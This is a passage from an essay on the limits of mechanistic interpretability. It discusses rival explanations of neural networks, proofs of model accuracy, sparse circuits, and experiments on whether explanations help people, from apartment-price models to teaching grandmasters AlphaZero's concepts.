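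In this example, the researcher could discover the mistake by running the model normally, because it still writes "is" after "the woman". A false account that also predicts the model's normal behaviour would be harder to catch. The paper reports that a standard search method found such false features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The translations in these experiments were linear, though slightly more flexible than rotations.

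Researchers can also test a translation on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiment about who receives the mango, the powerful translation worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. The researchers noticed this only because they thought to change the names.

We could also prefer the simplest explanation. This works only if the translation counts as part of the explanation, as the list of exceptions did in Dennett's pictures of bars. A three-step algorithm with a ten-layer translation would then no longer look simple. This would rule out the most absurd accounts, but there is no agreed way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who used simpler tools to read information out of networks had the same argument and never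 resolved it.

In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would make sense to reject an explanation because it has one more unit than a completely different one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by a wider set of virtues. One of these, scope, may help because an explanation that has to fit a network's behaviour on several tasks has more chances to fail. For very small networks, a proof may also rule out some rival explanations.

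### Networks that use several methods at once

Sometimes several explanations fit a network because it uses several methods. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When a version of Claude added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated that the sum was about 92, and another worked out that it ended in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. A further mechanism worked out the last two digits. It would therefore be partly right to say that the model estimates sums, and also partly right to say that it calculates digits.

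When Claude had to name the sport that Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" made several sports more likely, including football. Jordan's name separately made basketball more likely and other sports less likely. An explanation that mentioned only the name would be true but incomplete.

Some of the rival explanations in the XOR experiments may therefore be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network, but both could be true if the network contains duplicated parts. Showing that a circuit can compute XOR after everything else has been removed does not show how much the whole network relies on it.

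Beckmann and Queloz see the mixture as a reason to be careful about trusting a model. A model that gives good answers may be relying on a general principle or on many shortcuts, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone. Finding a circuit that implements the principle is not enough to justify trust, because other mechanisms may outweigh it. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when its premises were absurd. An explanation that described only the logical circuit would therefore be wrong about what the models do, even though it described the circuit accurately.

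The mechanisms can sometimes be separated. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an experiment in which researchers removed the weights that had little effect on a model's average performance. The model became much worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected.

### When the choice matters

Scientists often use several accounts of the same thing. London has both a street map and a Tube map, and nobody has to decide which one is correct, because people use them to answer different questions. Philosophers call this attitude explanatory pluralism when they apply it to science. One example is Potochnik's view that each idealized model picks out one causal pattern among many.

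Pluralism of this kind does not remove the difficulty that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately kept the question and the standards the same for every explanation. They note, however, that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. They also consider the pragmatic answer that people can accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network.

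Biologists have had a similar problem with models of living cells. According to *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), these models often contain many adjustable numbers, most of which can change enormously with almost no effect on the results. This makes prediction easier, because biologists do not need to know the numbers exactly, but it also makes it hard to learn from the model how the cell works.

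Suppose a cell makes a substance at a rate of *a* × *b*, where *a* is the amount of an enzyme and *b* is how fast each unit of it works. The measured rate is 6. One model has *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and another has *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. If a drug halves the amount of enzyme, both models correctly predict a rate of 3. If a drug adds one unit of enzyme, the first model predicts 3 × 3 = 9 and the second predicts 2 × 6 = 12. A doctor who planned to use only the drug that halves the enzyme could rely on either model.

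*When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) makes the same point about scientific models in general. When the data cannot determine a model's parameter values, the model may still predict well under familiar conditions, but scientists should not treat those values as facts about the system. This matters most when they intend to intervene on the part the values describe. The paper recommends reporting the whole range of values that fit the data.

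Similarly, before changing some of a network's weights, developers could collect several explanations of the network that have passed their tests and work out what each predicts about the change. If the predictions agree, they do not need to choose between the explanations for this decision, though all of them could still be wrong. If the predictions differ, they could try the change on a copy of the network and discard the explanations that predicted its effects wrongly.

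If understanding a system means being able to answer new questions about it, two explanations that give the same answers to every such question provide equal understanding, even if they describe the system in different terms. For example, physicists can use Lagrange's or Hamilton's formulation of mechanics and get the same predictions. Rival explanations of a neural network have usually passed only a limited set of tests, so researchers seldom know whether the explanations would also give the same answers to questions that haven't been tested.

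## How short a faithful explanation can be

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a faithful explanation of an advanced AI model probably can't be short enough to hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while people can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. They add that if such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

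Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry about what a short account would leave out. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and accidents often happen in those cases. A short account of a driving system might correctly describe how it behaves on every ordinary street but not how it responds to a child in a dinosaur costume. They cite months of work at DeepMind on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The researchers found a group of units that seemed to carry out one task, but those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

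### One behaviour or all of them

The argument is a convincing objection to explaining everything a model does in one paragraph, but a weaker objection to a short explanation of one behaviour. Summarising a large dictionary in a paragraph would lose most of the definitions, but one sentence about alphabetical order explains how to find any word.

The size of the file also overstates how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study patterns across many units rather than individual parts, but it also means that some of the terabytes make little difference to the model's behavior. Lillicrap and Kording's figure for image recognition, about 100,000 weights, gives a rough idea of how much is redundant. At two bytes each, those weights fill 200 kilobytes, which is far less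 than a terabyte but still 200 times too long for Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* goes further and concludes that no rules people could write down would capture everything a language model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules like those that engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing specialists, and expert systems turned out much weaker than language models. But the weakness of those programs does not show that every readable set of rules is weak. A set of ten billion rules might match a language model, and a person could read any one of them. The set would be too long to be useful, which is Hendrycks and Hiscott's point.

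### The complexity gap

Rudin argued that an explanation simpler than the original must be wrong somewhere. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a precise version of this, called the complexity gap theorem. Rao treats the model and its explanation as functions, *f* and *g*, which each give one output for every input. *K* is again Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The theorem is:

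if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

Here *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose *f* and *g* agreed on every input. They would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then *K*(*f*) would be no larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

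The theorem is about the complexity of what the model computes, not the size of its file. A terabyte network that only added two numbers would have a very small *K*(*f*), and a one-line explanation could match its output on every input. There is no general way to calculate *K*(*f*), so a developer cannot use the theorem to find out how much shorter an explanation of a particular network could be.

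An explanation can also be wrong on one input and still be right almost always. Suppose a program reads 100 yes-or-no answers and applies a short rule, except that it gives the opposite result for one arbitrary combination of answers. Recording that combination takes about 100 bits, so an explanation that omits it is about 100 bits shorter than the program and wrong in one case out of 1.3 × 10³⁰. With a thousand such exceptions, the explanation would be more than 90,000 bits shorter and still almost never wrong. A program that reverses every output of the original is about as complex as the original but always wrong. The difference in length is therefore a poor guide to how often an explanation fails.

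Rao distinguishes the expected error, an average over the cases likely to come up, from the worst-case error. When the only outputs are yes and no, the worst-case error is the same for an explanation that is wrong once and for one that is always wrong. Rao concludes that regulators cannot have all three of unrestricted model capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This follows for sufficiently complex models if "error" means the worst case, but not if it means the average. Rao also advises that a rule requiring explanations should state how much error is allowed, which is sensible under either meaning.

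A rare exception may still matter, like the hidden pattern of 50 inputs that random tests almost never include. Researchers can't tell from the theorem which exceptions an explanation will miss, so they have to examine the network.

### What a shorter proof costs

On a small enough network, researchers can measure how much they lose by shortening an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

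Trying every input proves exactly how accurate a network is, but it took about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some percentage, measuring a proof's length by the number of operations needed to carry it out.

The explanation of the networks is simple. The attention part gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input contains 40, 39 and two much smaller numbers, 40 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying may fail for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

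Even part of this explanation saves a great deal of work. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network will be right about a mixture of numbers if it is right about certain simpler inputs. To cover the input (12, 30, 50, 7), for example, the proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, 50, the last number, 7, and at most one of the other two. No input to be checked contains more than three different numbers, so the work grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Together with some other savings, this reduced the proof to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than before. The researchers then used the rest of the explanation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike:

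| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without keeping related quantities together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof that skips a calculation has to assume the least favourable result. Suppose the right answer's lead over its competitors is the sum of two quantities. When the largest number is even, the first is 10 and the second is 0, and when it is odd, these values are swapped. The lead is always 10, but a proof that bounds each quantity separately shows only that neither falls below 0, so it cannot guarantee any lead. A better guarantee has to use the fact that one quantity is high when the other is low. The researchers used a similar fact to raise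 the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

Small errors that nobody can explain cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and 100 unexplained parts of the network each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If they vary independently, their combined effect is typically about 1, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that uses no information about how they combine has to allow for all 100 lowering the lead at once, by 10, so it can't guarantee that the network is right. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

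They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a network could be reliable even if no one can give a short proof that it is. A weak guarantee may therefore come from a conservative proof rather than a bad explanation. Still, among certain proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method for evaluating explanations because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

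### Proofs that exposed gaps in explanations

Jaburi had already helped apply the method to a dispute between two research teams. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine reorderings of five cards. Given two reorderings, such as swapping the top two cards and moving the bottom card to the top, the network has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five cards have 120 reorderings, which makes 14,400 pairs.

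In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks instead sort the reorderings into classes, such as all those that move the second card to fourth place. Both teams found real regularities in the weights, but neither explained the whole calculation. Chughtai's team did not show how the units carry out the multiplication, and Stander's description also fitted weights that would do the task badly. When Wu's team turned Stander's explanation into a proof, the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was 0 percent for all 100 networks.

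Wu's team then found further structure in the weights and proposed an explanation that accounts for both sets of regularities. To test it on a network, they built an idealized copy that follows the explanation exactly. The copy is so symmetrical that checking one pair of reorderings covers all 14,400. They calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the right answer leads by 8 in the copy, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right too. This method took about a third of the time needed to try every pair.

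The proof guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the other half. The researchers found that many of the networks in the second half did not work as the new explanation required. Some, for instance, lacked combinations of weights that the explanation needed. All 100 networks showed the regularities that earlier teams had reported, and Wu and colleagues discovered the gap in their understanding only because the proofs failed.

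Stander's team had also tested its explanation by intervening on networks. Wu's team repeated these interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions would not have revealed the mistake. A tight guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation, because a false account of the weights would be unlikely to produce one.

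### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest number, has since studied how small a network must be for anyone to explain it completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not been able to explain it fully.

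Many of these networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For two numbers, *x* and *y*, such a network is easy to design by hand. One unit holds *y* − *x* if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for *x* − *y*. The score for the first position is the first unit's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the input (3, 5), the units hold 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

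ARC's trained network for this task has 10 parameters and works in nearly the same way. For some inputs, it multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by at most about one part in 2,048 before comparing them, so it can give the wrong answer when the numbers are almost equal. ARC calculated from the weights alone that errors should occur on about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

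ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting its bits of "surprise". Each yes-or-no fact that has to be checked, such as whether a weight is positive, adds one bit. ARC's explanation of this network relies on 18 such facts. It also requires two pairs of numbers to agree to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits, for a total of 40. Anything still surprising about the network's accuracy would add to the total. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that went into training the network, also measured in bits. ARC thinks 40 is plausibly about right for this network.

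The network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out what several of the network's 16 units do. Some approximately track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one recent number. This helps because when the largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second-largest. For example, the largest of 4, 9 and 7 is still 9 if 4 or 7 is left out, but it is 7 if 9 is left out. ARC used this idea to design its own network with 22 units, which was right 99 percent of the time.

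But most of the trained network's other units are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design. The errors in its approximate descriptions also grew as it moved on to more complicated units. ARC can explain how a network could do the task, but not why this network is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that figure from the weights as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs.

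A list of 432 numbers fits on a page or two, so its length cannot be what makes it hard to explain. This is a more serious problem for interpretability than the terabytes Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, because it means that even a small amount of information can be hard to explain. ARC's standard is very demanding, though, and someone who falls short of it may still answer many questions about a network. Meeting the standard might not produce understanding, either. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates such quantities automatically, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

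### Networks trained to have short circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers.

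"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studied networks trained with most of their weights set to zero. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit's parts severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the network could not easily take over.

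One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention uses the detector to find the opening mark and then copies its type. This explanation is short enough to hold in mind and includes every part of the circuit. It does not cover everything those parts do, because they also have 41 connections to the rest of the network.

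Another task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The network detects opening brackets, averages the detector's activity over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted from this explanation that the network should fail on long lists, before they had seen it do so. Two opening brackets among 20 symbols give the same average as one among 10, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. The network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment with brackets, by contrast, simplified versions had hidden how the original would behave on new cases.

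These results come from a favourable selection, because Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits easy to understand. Sparse networks are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

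Researchers have tried to explain an existing network by training a sparse one alongside it, with translations between the two at each layer. If the sparse network could replace the original without changing the answers, developers could study its circuits instead. The results are preliminary, and researchers would still have to check how much of the computation happens in the translations.

A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. A complete set of such explanations for a network with millions of nonzero weights would be much too long to hold in mind.

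## Whether people who are given a simplification understand more

Researchers have checked the explanation of the quotation-mark circuit against the network, and it takes a minute to read. Someone who has read it may still be unable to answer new questions about the network. Asking readers whether they understand is easy but unreliable, because people often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

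The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as can openers and zips, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then asked them to rate 48 items. Each person wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave new ratings. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

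All of these ratings are opinions, so the drop does not measure how much people knew, but it does show that they had little basis for their first ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

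Readers can also be misled by an explanation that has nothing to do with what a network has learned. In a talk called *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture influenced an image classifier. In 2018 she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. This made the network's answers meaningless, but the maps looked virtually the same. During the talk she swapped two of the maps on the screen and told the audience that they had not noticed the change.

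Scientists can also think they understand more than they do. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before collecting data. Someone who has read an explanation of a network can similarly write down what they expect the network to do before running it.

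### Predicting a model with and without its explanation

The usual test of whether an explanation helps is to have people predict a model's answers, read explanations of some of its other answers, and predict again. In a second version, they see one input and the model's answer, and predict how the answer will change when someone edits the input. The second version is closer to the definition of understanding used here, because it tests whether people can predict what would happen if something were different.

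Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with 32 undergraduates. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The review network was right about 81 percent of the time, so anyone who could tell a positive sentence from a negative one could have predicted about 81 percent of its answers without knowing how it worked. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases on which the networks were wrong half the time.

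Before reading any explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63 percent of the answers on reviews and 71 percent on income. Hase and Bansal then gave each group one kind of explanation. LIME listed the words or facts that mattered most, with weights. Anchors were rules that nearly guaranteed the same answer. Prototypes were similar examples the network had stored, and boundary explanations were small edits that would reverse the answer. One group received all four:

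| Explanation | Change on reviews (points) | Change on income (points) | Average rating on reviews (1 to 7) | Average rating on income (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's effect on the income data was clearly larger than chance. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by version of the test instead, prototypes improved people's predictions of the effects of edits by 9.5 points. That makes two clear results out of 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one if no explanation helped. Nobody took the second round without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed some real benefits.

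People rated explanations on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings were a poor guide to how well people then predicted the effects of edits. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points.

In one case, the explanations did not show which changes to a sentence would change the review network's answer. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Hase and Bansal changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the answer became negative. The anchor for the original sentence was the single word "bittersweet", which was enough for a positive answer, but the anchor did not show what the answer would be without that word. LIME gave small weights to all three changed words, so a reader would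 not have expected the changes to matter. Only 7 of the 13 responses people gave after reading the explanations were correct.

These networks were tiny compared with current language models, and the methods are older than the circuit diagrams discussed above, but the same kind of comparison is still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made one using their English descriptions of a model's activity. Investigators who read the descriptions got better results, but these investigators were AI systems, so the study doesn't show that a person would have gained as much.

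### Catching a model's mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Two groups used a simple formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One of these groups saw the formula, and the other saw only its estimates. Two more groups used a version with eight factors, again either visible or hidden. The estimates were the same for everyone.

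The visible formula was a perfectly faithful explanation because it was the model itself, and the shorter version was about as simple as an explanation can be. In the first experiment, people who saw the shorter version were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But they followed its good estimates no more closely than people who had the eight-factor model with its formula hidden. Departing from those estimates was a mistake, because the model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people who adjusted its estimates.

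The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was far too much. People who could see a formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The result was similar in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In a third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they learned there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. One possible reason is that pricing an apartment without the model makes people look at it properly. Another is that people in the earlier experiments had just written down a guess at the model's estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed it accurately, so they started from a figure that was too high.

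The fourth experiment left out this guess, and people who saw the formula still did worse. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups no longer clearly differed. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. The researchers tested only one model and one kind of decision. Their participants were also not estate agents, who might have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning.

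*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, but these did not significantly improve the decisions.

Guo and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner would not need such explanations. Suppose a doctor sees a patient's data *x* and a model's prediction *ŷ*, together with an explanation *z* that a program has calculated from those two. Since *z* comes entirely from *x* and *ŷ*, it contains no further information about the patient:

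best average result with *x*, *ŷ* and *z* = best average result with *x* and *ŷ*

This assumes that the doctor already knows exactly how the data and predictions relate to the disease. Real doctors do not, so an explanation can still help them use the information they have. Similarly, piece values in chess are useful only because no player can search the whole game.

Some decisions also leave little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for one that does not and, say, 0.5 for not ordering one. If 40 percent of patients are ill, a doctor who never orders a biopsy averages 0.5, while one who always knows who is ill averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If only 2 percent are ill, perfect knowledge raises the average to just 0.51. A study of that decision would find almost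 no benefit from even the best explanation. Researchers should work out how much anyone could gain before concluding that an explanation has failed.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero's moves

Chess is good for testing whether people can learn from a network, because the best programs play better than any person and researchers can easily mark the answers. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its network that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

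AlphaZero explores many possible continuations from a position and chooses one. The researchers recorded the network's activity along the chosen line and along lines the program considered worse. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in that activity, and looked for directions that gave a higher score at every step of the chosen line:

*v* · *z*(chosen) > *v* · *z*(rejected)

Here *z* is a list of numbers describing the network's activity, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products. If the activity is (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 1) on the rejected one, the direction (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3. Many other directions would also work, so the method favours those that use few of the numbers.

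Many of the directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student learned faster from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The researchers then discarded 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns in human games accounted for them too well. If people could learn the few concepts that remained, that would not show that they could learn most of what AlphaZero has learned, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimistic principle requires something closer to that.

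The students in the main experiment were among the best players in the world, and included former and current world champions. Each of them studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
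|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight and tempt Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for only a knight and a bishop. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

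The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, and the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to come from luck alone, but it would be much less certain. Each concept also went to only one player, so when a player failed to learn one, we can't tell whether another player would have learned it.

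The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They did test the effect of unrelated material on earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less about a concept from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate it. The same test with human players would have shown whether they had learned the particular concepts.

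If the players did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they did so without a verbal explanation. The researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, and say that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. Such knowledge would resemble a kind Leibniz described, in which we recognise red on sight but can't say how. The players may have become able to answer new questions about AlphaZero's choices, but the study did not test whether they could say when a concept would stop working.

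### Reading a program's games

The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan for their book *Game Changer*, takes longer over the same task. In a 2022 interview in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, he describes how he works out why a program prefers a move. He has programs play many games from the position under different conditions, then looks for what the games have in common. He may find, for example, that one side has to exchange queens or rooks. This gives him a reason he can use in other positions, which the program's preferred move alone would not.

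Sadler is less impressed by software that explains moves automatically. He says one such program, DecodeChess, mixes a very good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones. A strong player might pick out the useful one, but the people who most need an explanation would find that hardest. Very weak players are easier to help, because a program that flags their obvious blunders gives them enough to work on.

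Sadler also warns that the readable part of a program may not be the part that makes it strong. Older versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, judged positions by a formula that programmers wrote by hand, with terms for features such as the number of pawns and the safety of the king. Anyone could read the formula, but according to Sadler many of its first judgements were wrong. The program played well because it searched millions of positions, and this search, which no person could follow, corrected the errors. He sees more promise in Leela, a program modelled on AlphaZero, whose network plays like a strong International Master without looking ahead.

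People have sometimes applied what they learned from a program's games to ideas they hadn't seen in those games. Sadler recalls Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped Magnus Carlsen prepare for matches, explaining an idea by saying that AlphaZero had liked one thing and so might like another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play the idea. We would expect this kind of reasoning from someone who had understood the program and not just memorised its moves, although the story doesn't mention anyone checking whether AlphaZero would have favoured the idea.

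### What the learners already knew

The grandmasters knew a great deal about chess but did not understand AlphaZero's network, and no one had explained its weights to them. If the lesson worked, they used their knowledge of chess to learn from examples of the network's choices. That would answer the paradox that people seem to need to understand a system before they can use a simplification of it, because they would need to know only the system's subject. Knowing the subject requires much less than understanding the system, and people can learn it in other ways.

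Kim says that the lesson relied heavily on the grandmasters' ability "to connect the dots", because it showed only what AlphaZero would have played. The researchers chose this format to avoid the known faults of explanation methods. Kim spent hours, if not days, trying to understand a single concept. Having ideas in common with the network also helps the grandmasters. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's activity, although it had learned without human games.

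This does not prove that mastery is necessary, because Schut and colleagues did not try to teach weaker players. They chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could go beyond it, and they accept that others may need a different kind of teaching. The computer students also had to know some chess, as the researchers report that they could not train one from scratch on the example positions alone.

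The apartment experiments are better evidence that prior knowledge matters, because people with different backgrounds used the same formula. The researchers saw that it put too high a price on extra bathrooms, and invented the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to exploit this. Participants had most of the information needed to notice the same flaw, but the researchers also knew that such a formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, and they were looking for a weakness. A short warning gave participants much of the same advantage, so a reader may sometimes need only a hint about where to look.

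People who read explanations of language models often have the necessary background without noticing it. For example, anyone who knows some American geography can easily follow the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A label or a few examples may not be enough to understand an unfamiliar concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, to help them find out why their ideas fail.
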